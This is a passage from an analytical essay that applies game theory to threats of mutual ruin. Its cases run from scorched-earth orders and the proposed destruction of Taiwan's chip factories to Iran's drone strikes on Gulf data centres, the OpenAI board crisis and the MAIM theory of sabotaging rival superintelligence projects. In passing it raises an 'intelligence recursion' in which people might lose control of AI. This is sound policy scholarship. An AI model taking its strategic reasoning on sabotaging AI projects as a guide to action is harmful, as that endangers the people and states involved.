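More than a billion barrels of Kuwaiti oil burned, and crews did not cap the last well until 6 November. The burned oil was only about 1% of the reserves that Kuwait claims, so Iraq had interrupted Kuwait's use of the resource without destroying it. A United Nations commission later awarded about $52 billion in compensation for the invasion, including $14.7 billion for losses in Kuwait's oil sector, and Iraq finished paying in 2022.

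Bush's warning probably failed because he had little left to threaten by the time most of the wells burned. The coalition was already bombing Iraq and driving its army out of Kuwait. Removing Saddam from power would have been a further penalty, but the coalition's mandate was to free Kuwait. A clear promise to leave Saddam in power only if the wells survived might have given him a reason to spare them, had he believed it.

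### Telling denial from spite

A destroyed bridge is useless to the enemy whether its owner acted to deny them its use or out of spite, so the destruction alone doesn't reveal the motive. One person can easily have both motives, and official orders tend to mention only denial, the more respectable one. The best clue in these cases is whether the destroyer accepted a less damaging way to keep the resource from the enemy. The French navy planned to sink its ships in a way that would let it raise them later, while Hitler refused the option of disabling factories temporarily.

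Another clue to motive is how much the enemy needed the resource. German bridges would have helped the Allied advance immediately, so an officer could have good military reasons to destroy one. Kuwait's wells would not have helped the coalition in the same way, so revenge is a more likely motive there. Neither clue is conclusive, because commanders in a hurry may choose the surest method of destruction or misjudge what the enemy needs.

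These cases also don't show how strongly anyone preferred ruin to losing control. By the formula used earlier for lotteries, a party with a 10% chance of keeping control should destroy the resource if its *L* is above 0.11, and a party with no chance should destroy it if its *L* is above zero. Reuter, Laborde, Hitler and Saddam had almost no prospect of keeping what they ordered destroyed, so their choices could reflect either a weak preference for ruin or an extreme one.

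### Destruction after the bargaining is over

The same formula explains why destruction tends to come late. A party with an *L* of 0.25 will not destroy what it holds until its chance of keeping control falls below 20%. A threat could win concessions before that point, because both sides have something to lose. By the time the party prefers to carry out its threat, its rival is close to victory and has less reason to offer anything.

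Carrying out a threat can still build a reputation that helps in the next dispute. That might have mattered to Saddam, who stayed in power for another 12 years, but not to Hitler, who killed himself within six weeks of the decree. The officers at Scapa Flow and Toulon acted more out of duty and honour than with future negotiations in mind.

The late timing also means that a long period of restraint should not reassure a rival. The French fleet lay in port for more than two years, and its crews sank most of it in a few hours when France's chance of keeping it fell.

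### Who will carry out the order

Leaders who ordered destruction needed other people to carry it out, and those people may expect to live among the ruins after the leader has gone. In Germany in 1945, this gave miners, mayors and industrialists a strong reason to stall. But Saddam's engineers in Kuwait were going home to Iraq, where he still ruled and could punish anyone who had disobeyed.

Whether an order to destroy is carried out also depends on the kind of resource. A few thousand sailors under naval discipline can sink a fleet in harbour before anyone has time to reconsider, because the ships are all in one place. Hitler's decree covered thousands of sites under different authorities and took weeks to carry out, which gave opponents many chances to interfere.

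If an order must pass through five people, each of whom is 80% likely to do their part, it will succeed only 33% of the time. A rival who thinks there is an even chance that the leader means the threat should then put the chance of destruction at about 16%. In the earlier bluffing example, the rival would yield only if that chance was at least 20%, so it should now resist. With two people in the chain, the chance rises to 32%, and the rival should yield. A leader who wants others to believe a threat therefore has reason to cut people out of the chain, or to choose them for loyalty, as Reuter was able to do.

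Subordinates are sometimes more willing to destroy a resource than their leaders are. In May 1945 Germany's new head of state, Admiral Karl Dönitz, cancelled a plan to scuttle the submarine fleet because it would have violated the terms of a partial surrender, but many crews sank their boats anyway. Even after a rival makes a deal with the leader, officers who consider the deal shameful may destroy the resource.

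The evidence about disobedience is also biased, because people who had served a defeated regime gained a great deal by claiming afterwards that they had saved something from it. General Dietrich von Choltitz, who surrendered Paris in 1944 despite Hitler's order to leave it in ruins, took credit for sparing the city, but the historian Lionel Dardenne called his version a "self-serving fantasy". It is hard to establish how much the city's survival owed to Choltitz's conscience and how much to his lack of time and explosives.

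### Why ruins cannot show how often threats succeed

Most threats found by looking for destroyed assets will be failures, because a threat that works leaves the fleet or factory intact. Suppose leaders make 100 threats of destruction, rivals yield to 80, and the leaders carry out half of the remaining 20. Now suppose leaders make only 20 threats, rivals yield to none, and the leaders again carry out half. Both scenarios produce ten cases of destruction, although the threats succeed 80% of the time in the first and never in the second.

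The cases that ended in destruction are also an unrepresentative sample of failures. They exclude bluffers who backed down and leaders whose subordinates refused to act. Some involved no threat, as at Scapa Flow, where the British had received no demand to which they could yield. Secret and disbelieved threats are likely to be overrepresented in the sample, because a rival who knows about a threat and believes it has more reason to give way.

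A proper count would start with disputes in which one side could have destroyed something valuable, then check what each side said and did. It would include crises that ended without ruin, such as the Cuban missile crisis, but successful threats would still be hard to identify. A government that gives in to a threat usually has reasons to deny it, and one that never dared to challenge its rival may leave no record of why. Fear that the French fleet would scuttle itself or sail to Britain may have helped persuade Germany to leave it in French hands in 1940. If so, the ships that the French later sank at Toulon had earlier been part of a successful threat.

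Bush's letter to Saddam warned Iraq not to use chemical or biological weapons or destroy the oil installations. Iraq set fire to hundreds of oil wells anyway. It did not use chemical or biological weapons against the coalition, which may mean that this part of the warning worked, or that Saddam had other reasons to hold back.

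## Threats to chip factories, data centres and an AI company

In the scorched-earth cases, the people who held the ships, factories or oil wells also gave the order to destroy them. But allies, suppliers, enemies or staff could often ruin an AI resource that they don't own. Since 2021, American writers have proposed destroying Taiwan's chip factories, Iran has bombed data centres in the Gulf, and a dispute over who should run OpenAI has nearly caused the company to collapse. Only some of these cases fit the definition of preferring mutual destruction to losing control.

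### The "broken nest" plan for Taiwan

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, including those used to train large AI models. China claims Taiwan and has not ruled out taking it by force. *Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021) proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's factories if China invaded. The title comes from a Chinese proverb meaning that no egg stays whole beneath a broken nest. The article appeared in the US Army War College's journal and was the college's most downloaded paper of 2021, according to the trade publication Data Center Dynamics.

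McKinney and Harris thought China could probably conquer Taiwan even if the United States fought to defend it. A Chinese analyst with naval connections told them China aimed to complete an invasion in 14 hours and expected the Americans and Japanese to need 24 hours to respond. If the defenders could not stop an invasion, they could still make sure it hurt China's economy. In 2020 Chinese factories produced only 6% of the chips China used, so losing TSMC would cripple the country's high-tech industries in the middle of a war.

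To make the threat believable, McKinney and Harris suggested a mechanism that would destroy the factories automatically once Taiwan confirmed an invasion. Taiwan's leaders would announce in advance that they would never let an enemy have the factories, and the United States would plan to evacuate the engineers who run them. Taiwan could also aim missiles at chip factories on the mainland, and the United States and its allies could prepare an embargo on chip exports to China.

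They conceded that none of these punishments alone would deter China, so they added reassurance. Washington would state clearly that it had no plans to support Taiwanese independence, so that Beijing would not think that waiting meant losing the island. The aim is to preserve a third outcome that both sides prefer to destruction.

Their precedent is Sweden, which threatened to destroy its iron mines if Nazi Germany invaded. Germany never invaded, but it could buy Swedish ore for most of the war, which gave it another good reason not to. China likewise buys many Taiwanese chips.

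### Whose preference is it?

Some of the plan's best-known supporters are American. Elbridge Colby, whom Donald Trump chose in late 2024 as the Pentagon's head of policy, wrote in 2023 that it would be "insane" to let China have TSMC intact. In 2024 he called disabling or destroying the company "table stakes" if China was taking over Taiwan. He also rejected the idea that Taiwan should decide, because the matter was "far too important for the rest of us". Colby wrote these posts before he had the job, so they are evidence of his own view but do not establish American policy.

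If Colby meant what he wrote, he would rather nobody had the factories than China had them, so he assigns the United States an *L* above 0. Destroying them would be a large sacrifice. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said in 2024 that the United States bought 92% of its leading-edge chips from TSMC. But a Chinese conquest might cut off that supply anyway, in which case destroying the factories would do Americans little further harm.

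Taiwan's position is different, because its 23.5 million people would have to live with the result. Once the island had fallen, many of them would probably prefer to keep the factories intact so that they still had an industry. Taiwan, as the owner, may therefore have an *L* below 0 while its ally has one above 0.

Robert O'Brien, a former US national security adviser, compared destroying the factories to Britain's attack on the French fleet in 1940. The comparison is apt, because Britain also destroyed a recent ally's property to keep it from the enemy. But in their original proposal, McKinney and Harris wanted the United States to avoid anything that China would consider an act of war, and an American attack on the factories could easily be one.

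### Why critics doubt the threat would work

China can exploit the unequal harm. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* says Chinese officials have used the proposal to tell Taiwanese people that Washington sees them as pawns. In March 2023 the foreign minister, Qin Gang, asked why the United States was secretly drawing up a "plan for the destruction of Taiwan". The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* adds a military objection, that Taiwan's own forces need advanced chips for their missiles.

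McKinney and Harris anticipated part of this objection. They replied that even if Taiwan carried out every threat, its people would suffer far less than in a war between the United States and China. That is a good argument if the choice is between their plan and such a war, but the war could still happen under their plan.

Yadav and Reason, in a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, expected China to find the threat unconvincing because Taiwan's government might prefer to wait and see how the fighting went. Blowing up the country's main industry could ruin morale and would remove one of Washington's reasons for trying to retake the island.

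An automatic mechanism would take the decision away from a hesitant government, but somebody would have to choose what sets it off. Yadav and Reason cite an analysis in which China first seizes Kinmen and nearby islands, then the Penghu Islands, and only then lands on Taiwan's west coast. If the first landing set off the mechanism, it would destroy Taiwan's chip factories over a few small islands, in a war that Taiwan might go on to win. Waiting for the last landing would give Chinese forces time to find and disable the mechanism.

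Another objection is that chips are not why China wants Taiwan. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that China's claim is older than the semiconductor industry, and argues that it would be just as strong if Taiwan were a poor farming society. This is a strong reply to the idea that wrecking the factories would leave China with nothing worth taking. It is a weaker reply to McKinney and Harris, who relied mainly on China's need for the chips. Even so, a government prepared to accept the other losses from an invasion might also accept losing the chips, and that loss shrinks as China learns to make more of its own.

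### Factories that would stop anyway

According to the same critique, demolition is also unnecessary. TSMC depends on American and allied companies for equipment that nobody else can make, so those companies could stop the factories by withholding parts and support.

In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that the Dutch company ASML had assured its government that it could remotely disable the extreme ultraviolet machines it supplies to TSMC (carried by the Bangkok Post as *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready*). ASML is the only manufacturer of these machines, which are about the size of a bus, cost more than €200 million each and print the smallest features on advanced chips. The report relied on anonymous sources, and both companies declined to comment. An invader might be able to block the shutdown signal, but the sources said the machines would soon stop working without ASML's spare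 parts.

Public remarks from Taiwan are closer to this approach than to demolition. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN that nobody could control the company by force, because an invasion would make its factories inoperable. Chen Ming-tong, then head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, said that China might capture the golden hen but would not get golden eggs. Such statements are easier to believe than a promise of self-destruction, because Taiwan's government would not have to do anything.

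A demolition threat adds less when the factories are likely to stop without it. Suppose China thinks there is an 80% chance that an embargo would stop them, and a 50% chance that Taiwan would carry out its threat. The threat then raises China's chance of losing the factories only from 80% to 90%. If the embargo has a 20% chance of working, the same threat raises it from 20% to 60%.

Among critics of the plan, the Council on Foreign Relations is confident that withholding equipment would be enough, while Yadav and Reason doubt that countries could keep up effective sanctions that also hurt themselves. Yadav and Reason agree that an occupied TSMC would struggle to stay at the cutting edge, and they consider quiet sabotage of key equipment more credible than demolition.

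If the factories would soon stop, China would gain nothing lasting by capturing them, and the United States would have little reason to destroy them. Destroying them would not end China's AI programme either. Yadav and Reason thought that training an advanced model on older chips might cost 10 to 20 times as much, or less, which a determined government could perhaps afford. Taiwan therefore fits the definition only if one expects China to keep the factories running and gain a decisive lead from them.

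### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres

Iran's attack on data centres in the Gulf did real damage but fits the definition much less well. Before sunrise on 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services* gives Amazon's account. The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and the fire suppression systems then caused water damage. The attack disrupted about 60 of Amazon's cloud services in the region.

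Amazon divides each region into zones with separate power and cooling so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. The drones hit two of the three zones in the Emirates. Banking, payments, delivery apps and business software had outages, and Amazon advised customers to move their work to other parts of the world.

Kahn's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) reports that Iran's Fars news agency said Iran had targeted the Bahrain site to find out what part such centres played in its enemies' military and intelligence work. The US military does use Amazon's cloud, including to run Anthropic's AI model Claude for some intelligence tasks, but nobody outside the military knows whether the strikes affected that work. It is also odd that Fars named Bahrain, because *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defence think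 tank RUSI, attributes the damage there to debris from a nearby strike. It judges that Iran "highly likely" aimed at the data centres in the Emirates, but does not extend that judgment to Bahrain.

The RUSI researchers doubt that Iran knew whether the buildings held military data. They suggest that it also wanted to disrupt daily life and hurt Gulf states that had spent heavily to attract American technology companies. The timing and the other targets support this. American and Israeli forces had begun a major assault that same weekend, killing Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran's response also hit airports, hotels, and oil and gas facilities in neighbouring countries, and a government worried mainly about who would control AI would have had little reason to bomb hotels.

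Iran was therefore punishing its opponents' partners. It did not own the data centres, and destroying them did not require it to give up any of its own AI resources. No rival was about to gain lasting control of AI through them either. A preventive strike on a rival's AI project would be closer to the definition if the attacker expected to lose its own project in return.

The strikes still make sense as a bargaining move. In Nash's 1953 theory, a good threat does much more harm to the rival than to the party making it, and drones are cheap compared with data centres. After the attack, an Iranian news agency published a list of "legitimate targets" that included Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Those companies and their Gulf hosts had more reason to take the list seriously because Iran had just hit Amazon. The threat could make them reconsider where to build, regardless of Iran's views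 on AI.

### OpenAI's board and its staff

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, comes closest to the definition. In November 2023 a nonprofit board governed the company. The board's mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. On 17 November it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. It relied partly on a memo in which Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a board member, accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying".

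Executives told OpenAI's board that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Helen Toner, a board member, replied that it would be consistent. Ilya Sutskever, who was also on the board, described the exchange under oath in October 2025 and recalled that Toner had put it even more directly (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*). In a letter at the time, staff also alleged that the board had said the company's destruction would be consistent with its mission (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023).

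Toner has not disowned the idea. In an interview reported by Robison (2023) in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*, she said that even OpenAI's collapse might "align with the mission". A company lawyer had told her that she would breach her legal duties if she did not resign and OpenAI fell apart. But she also said that the board dismissed Altman to strengthen OpenAI, and that the dispute was about trust and the board's ability to supervise the company.

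Toner's remark that the company's collapse would be consistent with its mission doesn't show that she preferred collapse to Altman's return. Her *L* could have been positive, but the remark doesn't prove it. Sutskever's *L* was clearly below 0, because he testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying OpenAI would serve its mission, but that this was definitely not one of them.

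On 20 November, OpenAI's staff made their own threat in a letter, saying they might leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported that more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed. The letter said only that they "may choose to resign", and some may have been bluffing. Even if only half the signatories had left, though, OpenAI would have lost about 45% of its staff.

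### How Microsoft's offer changed the choice

Quitting would normally have cost the staff their salaries and perhaps valuable shares, but Microsoft offered to employ all of them. Gulf News' *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment* reports that by the morning after Altman's dismissal, Microsoft had set up a subsidiary to receive them and buy out their shares, at an estimated cost of about $25 billion. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) puts the cost at up to $29 billion. The offer greatly improved the staff's disagreement point.

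The offer also made the board's disagreement point worse. A walkout might otherwise have scattered the team and left nobody in control of its work, but now much of the team could have continued under Altman at a company that the nonprofit did not govern. The board could still let OpenAI collapse, but it could no longer expect this to keep the technology from Altman.

A board member with an *L* of 0.5, who rated Altman's return at −0.5 and the scattering of the team at 0, would have let the company collapse rather than take him back. But if the same member rated the team's move to Microsoft at −1, taking Altman back was better than refusing if a walkout was more likely than not to take the team there. So a board that truly preferred ruin to losing control could still have given in.

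Toner's testimony supports this explanation. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) quotes her as saying that the offer "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the mission. She said it made the staff's threat much more credible and gave Altman more leverage. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said he had wanted to stop the staff from starting a rival company or taking jobs elsewhere. He denied demanding Altman's reinstatement but acknowledged vetoing some candidates for the new board.

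Sutskever testified that in the days after the dismissal the directors also discussed a third outcome, a merger in which the rival lab Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He opposed it and recalled that Toner was the most supportive. The talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised. Toner has disputed his account, according to the Marketing AI Institute.

Five days after dismissing Altman, the board voted to bring him back. Sutskever voted for this because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI, and called it "a Hail Mary", according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v Altman day 9 Microsoft OpenAI witnesses defend evolving partnership* (2026). The board's defeat was only partial, since Adam D'Angelo, one of the directors who had dismissed Altman, kept his seat, and a special committee investigated the dismissal.

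Much of this evidence comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which a jury decided in OpenAI's favour in 2026. The witnesses had reputations to protect, and some had money at stake, including Sutskever, who still had a financial interest in OpenAI when he testified. But Toner and Sutskever, who disagreed about a great deal, both said the prospect of losing the staff changed the board's decision.

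### Owners, destroyers and believers

| | Taiwan's chip factories | Amazon's Gulf data centres | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who controlled the resource | TSMC, under Taiwan's government | Amazon | The nonprofit board in law, but the staff had the skills |
| Who could ruin it | Taiwan, the United States, China or foreign suppliers | Iran | The staff by leaving, or the board by refusing to yield |
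| What the destroyer would lose | Taiwan its main industry, the United States most of its advanced chips | Very little | The board its organisation, the staff little after Microsoft's offer |
| Who believed the threat | Uncertain, because China has not invaded | Iran published its target list after the strikes | Enough of the board to reverse its decision |

The staff's threat probably worked because they would have lost little by carrying it out, so they did not need to prefer ruin to defeat. The board's position was more extreme, at least in Toner's words, but its willingness to see OpenAI collapse gave it little power over staff who could take their knowledge elsewhere.

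Chip factories are hard to move, but their engineers can move as easily as AI researchers. Evacuating TSMC's engineers would let the United States use their skills elsewhere, perhaps at the factory TSMC is building in Arizona. The United States would then lose less if the factories in Taiwan were destroyed, so an American threat to destroy them would be more believable. Taiwan would lose both the factories and the people who knew how to rebuild them, so its government has good reason to resist the evacuation.

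## Sabotage threats between states racing for superintelligence

A state that fears a rival's AI may want to attack before the rival finishes building it, even if the state feels no spite and would rather lose than see everything destroyed. Powell's 2006 paper on war as a commitment problem explains why, and his explanation also covers less violent attacks, such as sabotaging a research project.

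### Why a declining power attacks early

Suppose again that the prize is worth 100 and a fight would destroy 40 of it. A has an 80% chance of winning, so A expects 48 from fighting and B expects 12. Now suppose both sides know that B will soon have a weapon that raises its chance of winning from 20% to 90%.

An even split would give both sides more than a fight would today. But once B has the weapon, it will expect 54 from fighting and refuse to settle for less. A can then get at most 46, less than the 48 it expects from fighting now, so A attacks. B would do much better under an even split and would promise to keep to one, but nobody could enforce that promise once B became stronger.

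A smaller shift would make a deal possible. If the weapon raised B's chance only to 80%, B would later expect 48 from fighting, and A could still get up to 52 by waiting. In general, the declining side attacks when the shift is worth more than the fight would destroy. The winner collects 60, so a shift of 70 percentage points is worth 42, more than the 40 lost in fighting, while a shift of 60 points is worth only 36.

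In Powell's model, states divide their benefits in each period, so the rising side can also make early concessions to persuade the other side to wait. If a tenth of the prize is divided before the shift and B gives A all of it, A can get about 51 by waiting, and a deal becomes possible again. A slower shift leaves more time for such concessions.

Superintelligence could produce a more extreme shift in power than any ordinary weapon. If it let B win without a fight, A would have nothing left to bargain with and would get only what B chose to give. A would therefore attack now if it preferred war to defeat. If the war would ruin both sides, as a nuclear war probably would, A would attack only if its *L* were above 0. Powell's result therefore doesn't show that nuclear powers would go to war over AI.

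### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Sabotage might stop such a shift with far less harm than a war would cause. In March 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a theory of deterrence based on sabotage, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). It holds that a state making an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to disable the project. The name recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return.

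The theory starts from the premise that a rival's superintelligence is dangerous whether or not the rival controls it. A rival that controls it might, for instance, use it to invent weapons that make other countries' nuclear arsenals useless. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add that promises would not help. For example, an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. This is the problem Powell describes, in which the side gaining power cannot bind itself to keep its promises.

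The greatest worry is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. It could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one, and people might lose control of the AI in the process.

MAIM also requires that states can detect a dangerous project early. Training the most advanced AI takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Hendrycks and Khoja consider security at most AI companies remarkably lax, which makes spying easier.

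States must then be able to disable what they find, by covert sabotage or open attack. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the supply chains for the best chips are fragile too, and that a developer who tried to protect everything would fall behind in the race.

If all this is true, a government that tries to build superintelligence should expect to lose the project before completing it. That gives it a reason to accept limits and inspections, provided its rivals do too. Hendrycks and Khoja see deterrence as a route to such agreements, because wary states are unlikely to stop voluntarily without some way to catch and punish cheating.

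### How a threat to one project could become mutual ruin

Under MAIM, a state threatens to sabotage a rival's AI project, not to bring about mutual destruction. A successful attack delays the rival's AI and leaves both countries intact, and the attacker may keep its own AI. A state can therefore favour sabotage even if its *L* is well below 0. Suppose it values a continued balance of power at 0.8, domination by its rival at 0.3 and a ruinous war at 0. If the sabotage is sure to work unless war breaks out, the state should accept up to a 62.5% risk of war, even though it would much rather be dominated than fight such a war.

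Sabotage can lead to war if the early attacks fail. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes MAIM's escalation ladder, which runs from covert, narrow attacks to open, broadly damaging ones. Starting low gives the target a chance to back down. But a state that learns its mild attack achieved nothing must either give up or try a harsher one.

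As in brinkmanship, the risks of successive steps accumulate. If each of four steps carries a 10% risk of war, the combined risk is 34%. This is more than the 25% a state should accept if it values domination at 0.6 instead of 0.3.

Abecassis also distinguishes deterrence by denial, which makes the unwanted project likely to fail, from deterrence by punishment, which makes the rival suffer for it even if it succeeds. He doubts that sabotage can do more than delay superintelligence, and a delay matters little to a state that hopes to dominate the world. A threat strong enough to deter would probably have to include attacks on things unrelated to AI, making it much closer to a threat of mutual ruin.

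The target might also retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike on an American data centre would probably be even more dangerous. They suggest that China's leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war. If so, the threat of retaliation could deter China from the sabotage meant to keep the United States from racing for superintelligence.

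Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, or even on knowing who carried out an attack, because states disable a project when they see it as a threat. This answers the objection that AI sabotage would make a poor second strike, but it does not remove the attacker's fear of what the victim will do next. Hendrycks and Khoja also accept that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

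### Would a lead in AI be decisive?

Wildeford and Delaney question whether superintelligence would bring world domination. When they wrote, China was only about six months behind the United States and could probably steal an American model. States might also protect their nuclear forces well enough to keep deterring a more advanced rival.

Hendrycks and Khoja do not find a lead of only a few months reassuring, because a recursion could widen the capability gap very quickly. An unsigned comment defending MAIM beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article adds that stealing a model is arguably a kind of maiming attack, since it narrows the gap. This makes theft less of an objection to the theory, because a state that can keep up by stealing has little need to resort to bombing.

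Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that superintelligence will emerge through many small steps and at different times in different fields. Even a brilliant AI would need years to turn some discoveries into power, because people would have to test them and manufacture the results. In Powell's model, if power shifts slowly, the rising side has time to make concessions, and there may never be a year in which its rival does better by attacking.

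Mazarr's forecast is better for peace, but only if both sides believe it. He accepts that perceptions will matter at least as much as reality, and that a state expecting a sudden shift might act on that belief. Hendrycks and Khoja can point to AI companies openly planning for a recursion, and a foreign government may take those plans more seriously than Mazarr's forecast that they will disappoint.

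Rivals might also have less to fear from a decisive lead than they expect. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney distinguishes a decisive strategic advantage from an overwhelming one, which would let its holder get its way with negligible losses or risk. Even if the United States were sure to defeat China, doing so might still disrupt its trade, divert resources from its own growth, or risk a few surviving nuclear missiles hitting its cities. These dangers would give China some reason to hope that the United States would leave it alone.

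### Where to draw the line, and how to watch it

A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but no single event marks the start of a dangerous AI project. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing" problem, because a state can advance in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at recursion, where AIs design the next generation of AIs by themselves. They say disruption would clearly be warranted if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were doing this.

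Abecassis thinks this line comes dangerously late, because a recursion might move too fast for a rival to detect it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years. Abecassis also worries that developers often can't predict what their next model will be able to do, and that its abilities can improve after training. A foreign government would have to judge the same things from intelligence reports.

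Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. The United States has never specified exactly which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down its power grid. The comparison is not very close, because everyone would notice if the grid went down, however vague the threshold for retaliation, whereas a government might sincerely disagree with its rival about whether a recursion had begun. They also suggest that early, mild sabotage could show where the line lies, but it would not do so if the victim did not know who attacked it or why.

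Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand them. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat but is supposed to get them by making the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja would begin with ordinary espionage and move towards agreed verification. That solves this problem only if the espionage is good enough at the start, when mistakes are most likely.

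Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr made a broader criticism in an earlier RAND essay, which Mazarr quotes. They warned that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, producing a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja respond that poor information and sudden breakthroughs would make any race for superintelligence dangerous. They are right that the danger exists without MAIM, but an announced policy of sabotage could add to it by giving each side a reason to treat an ordinary fault in a data centre as the first attack.

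The two sides disagree less about possible remedies. Abecassis wants to set the line much earlier, when advanced chips are made or concentrated in data centres, because outsiders can monitor these steps more easily. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that better transparency could support earlier lines with wider safety margins.

### Why an unreliable attack may not deter

A state that expects sabotage may still decide to race. Rehman and his colleagues argued, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that stopping its own AI programme would leave a state about as badly off as losing the programme to an attack. If they are right, a state loses little by racing, even if its programme is then sabotaged.

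In the example of A and B, suppose B can either stay out of the race or try to build its weapon, and the two sides then divide the gains from peace equally, as Nash predicted. B gets 32 if it stays out and 74 if it succeeds unopposed. Successful sabotage restores the old balance, but any attack also destroys part of the prize.

| Part of the prize that the attack destroys | B's share if the attack works | B's share if the attack fails | How reliable the attack must be to deter B |
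| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 30 | 70 | 96% |
| 20 | 26 | 59 | 81% |
| 40 | 19 | 44 | 49% |

These numbers are illustrative, but they show why clean, limited sabotage is a weak deterrent. B risks so little by trying that the sabotage has to work almost every time. More destructive attacks can deter even if they are less reliable. A state that doubts it can stop a rival's project therefore has a reason to threaten wider damage, which is the drift towards punishment that Abecassis describes.

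Critics doubt that sabotage would be close to 96% reliable. Mazarr believes that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. MIRI's essay notes that developers can restore an earlier version of a damaged model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. Abecassis reports that the American and Chinese teams in tabletop exercises commonly sabotaged each other's projects. The attacks slowed both sides, but he had not seen them stop AI development in any game.

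Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM would be useful even if a rival continued its project. The rival would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research. It might also choose safer methods if states reserved their harshest threats for the riskiest ones. If it rejected inspections and hardened its project against sabotage despite repeated warnings, other states would have good evidence of its intentions and could consider "sober next steps".

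This is a reasonable case for using sabotage to gain time and information. But the danger of war lies in the "next steps", and a rival might harden its data centres simply because others have threatened to attack them. Mazarr recommends that states promise restraint and make their societies and AI systems more resilient. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience.

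### Would the leader back down?

Delaney estimates probabilities for the main steps of the argument, taking the United States as the leader and China as the state that might attack. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If it does, he gives a 60% chance that China's attacks will delay American AI by at least six months. If that happens too, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying the three gives about a 25% chance that all of these steps hold.

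The same figures imply a 17% chance that China damages American AI and the United States refuses to back down. Delaney does not say how many of those cases would end in a major war, and some might end with both sides accepting the damage. Still, 17% is a high probability for the outcome the theory is meant to prevent.

His estimates are personal judgments on matters with no close precedent, and the steps affect one another. For example, China is less likely to attack if it expects a fierce response. Delaney expects most Americans to care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world. But the United States might think China is bluffing, since little action followed many of its past "final warnings". Wildeford and Delaney add that political opponents could portray a negotiated slowdown as giving in to blackmail.

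Delaney suggests that people who want MAIM to succeed might favour building data centres in remote places, away from important military and civilian facilities, so that sabotage would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a war. People who prefer an American lead would instead want measures such as well-protected data centres and a firm commitment to retaliate. Either policy could work better than a mixture in which the United States threatens massive retaliation but China still expects it to back down.

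### What game theory adds

In Hendrycks and colleagues' theory, fear of sabotage keeps the peace, ideally with little actual sabotage. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) reaches a less hopeful result in a series of games between the United States and China. His simplest game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does. Both countries choose sabotage, although mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth.

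The following example uses different payoffs from Root's but keeps their structure. Suppose each country gets 3 if neither sabotages the other and 1 if both do. If only one does, it gets 4 and its victim gets 0. Each country then does better by sabotaging, whether its rival holds back (4 instead of 3) or sabotages too (1 instead of 0).

Root then adds repeated play, pre-emptive strikes and "wonder weapons" made possible by AGI, each of which makes the competition worse. Repetition usually helps players cooperate by letting them punish cheating later, but it offers little protection when one side might lose its ability to respond, as with Fearon's gunslingers.

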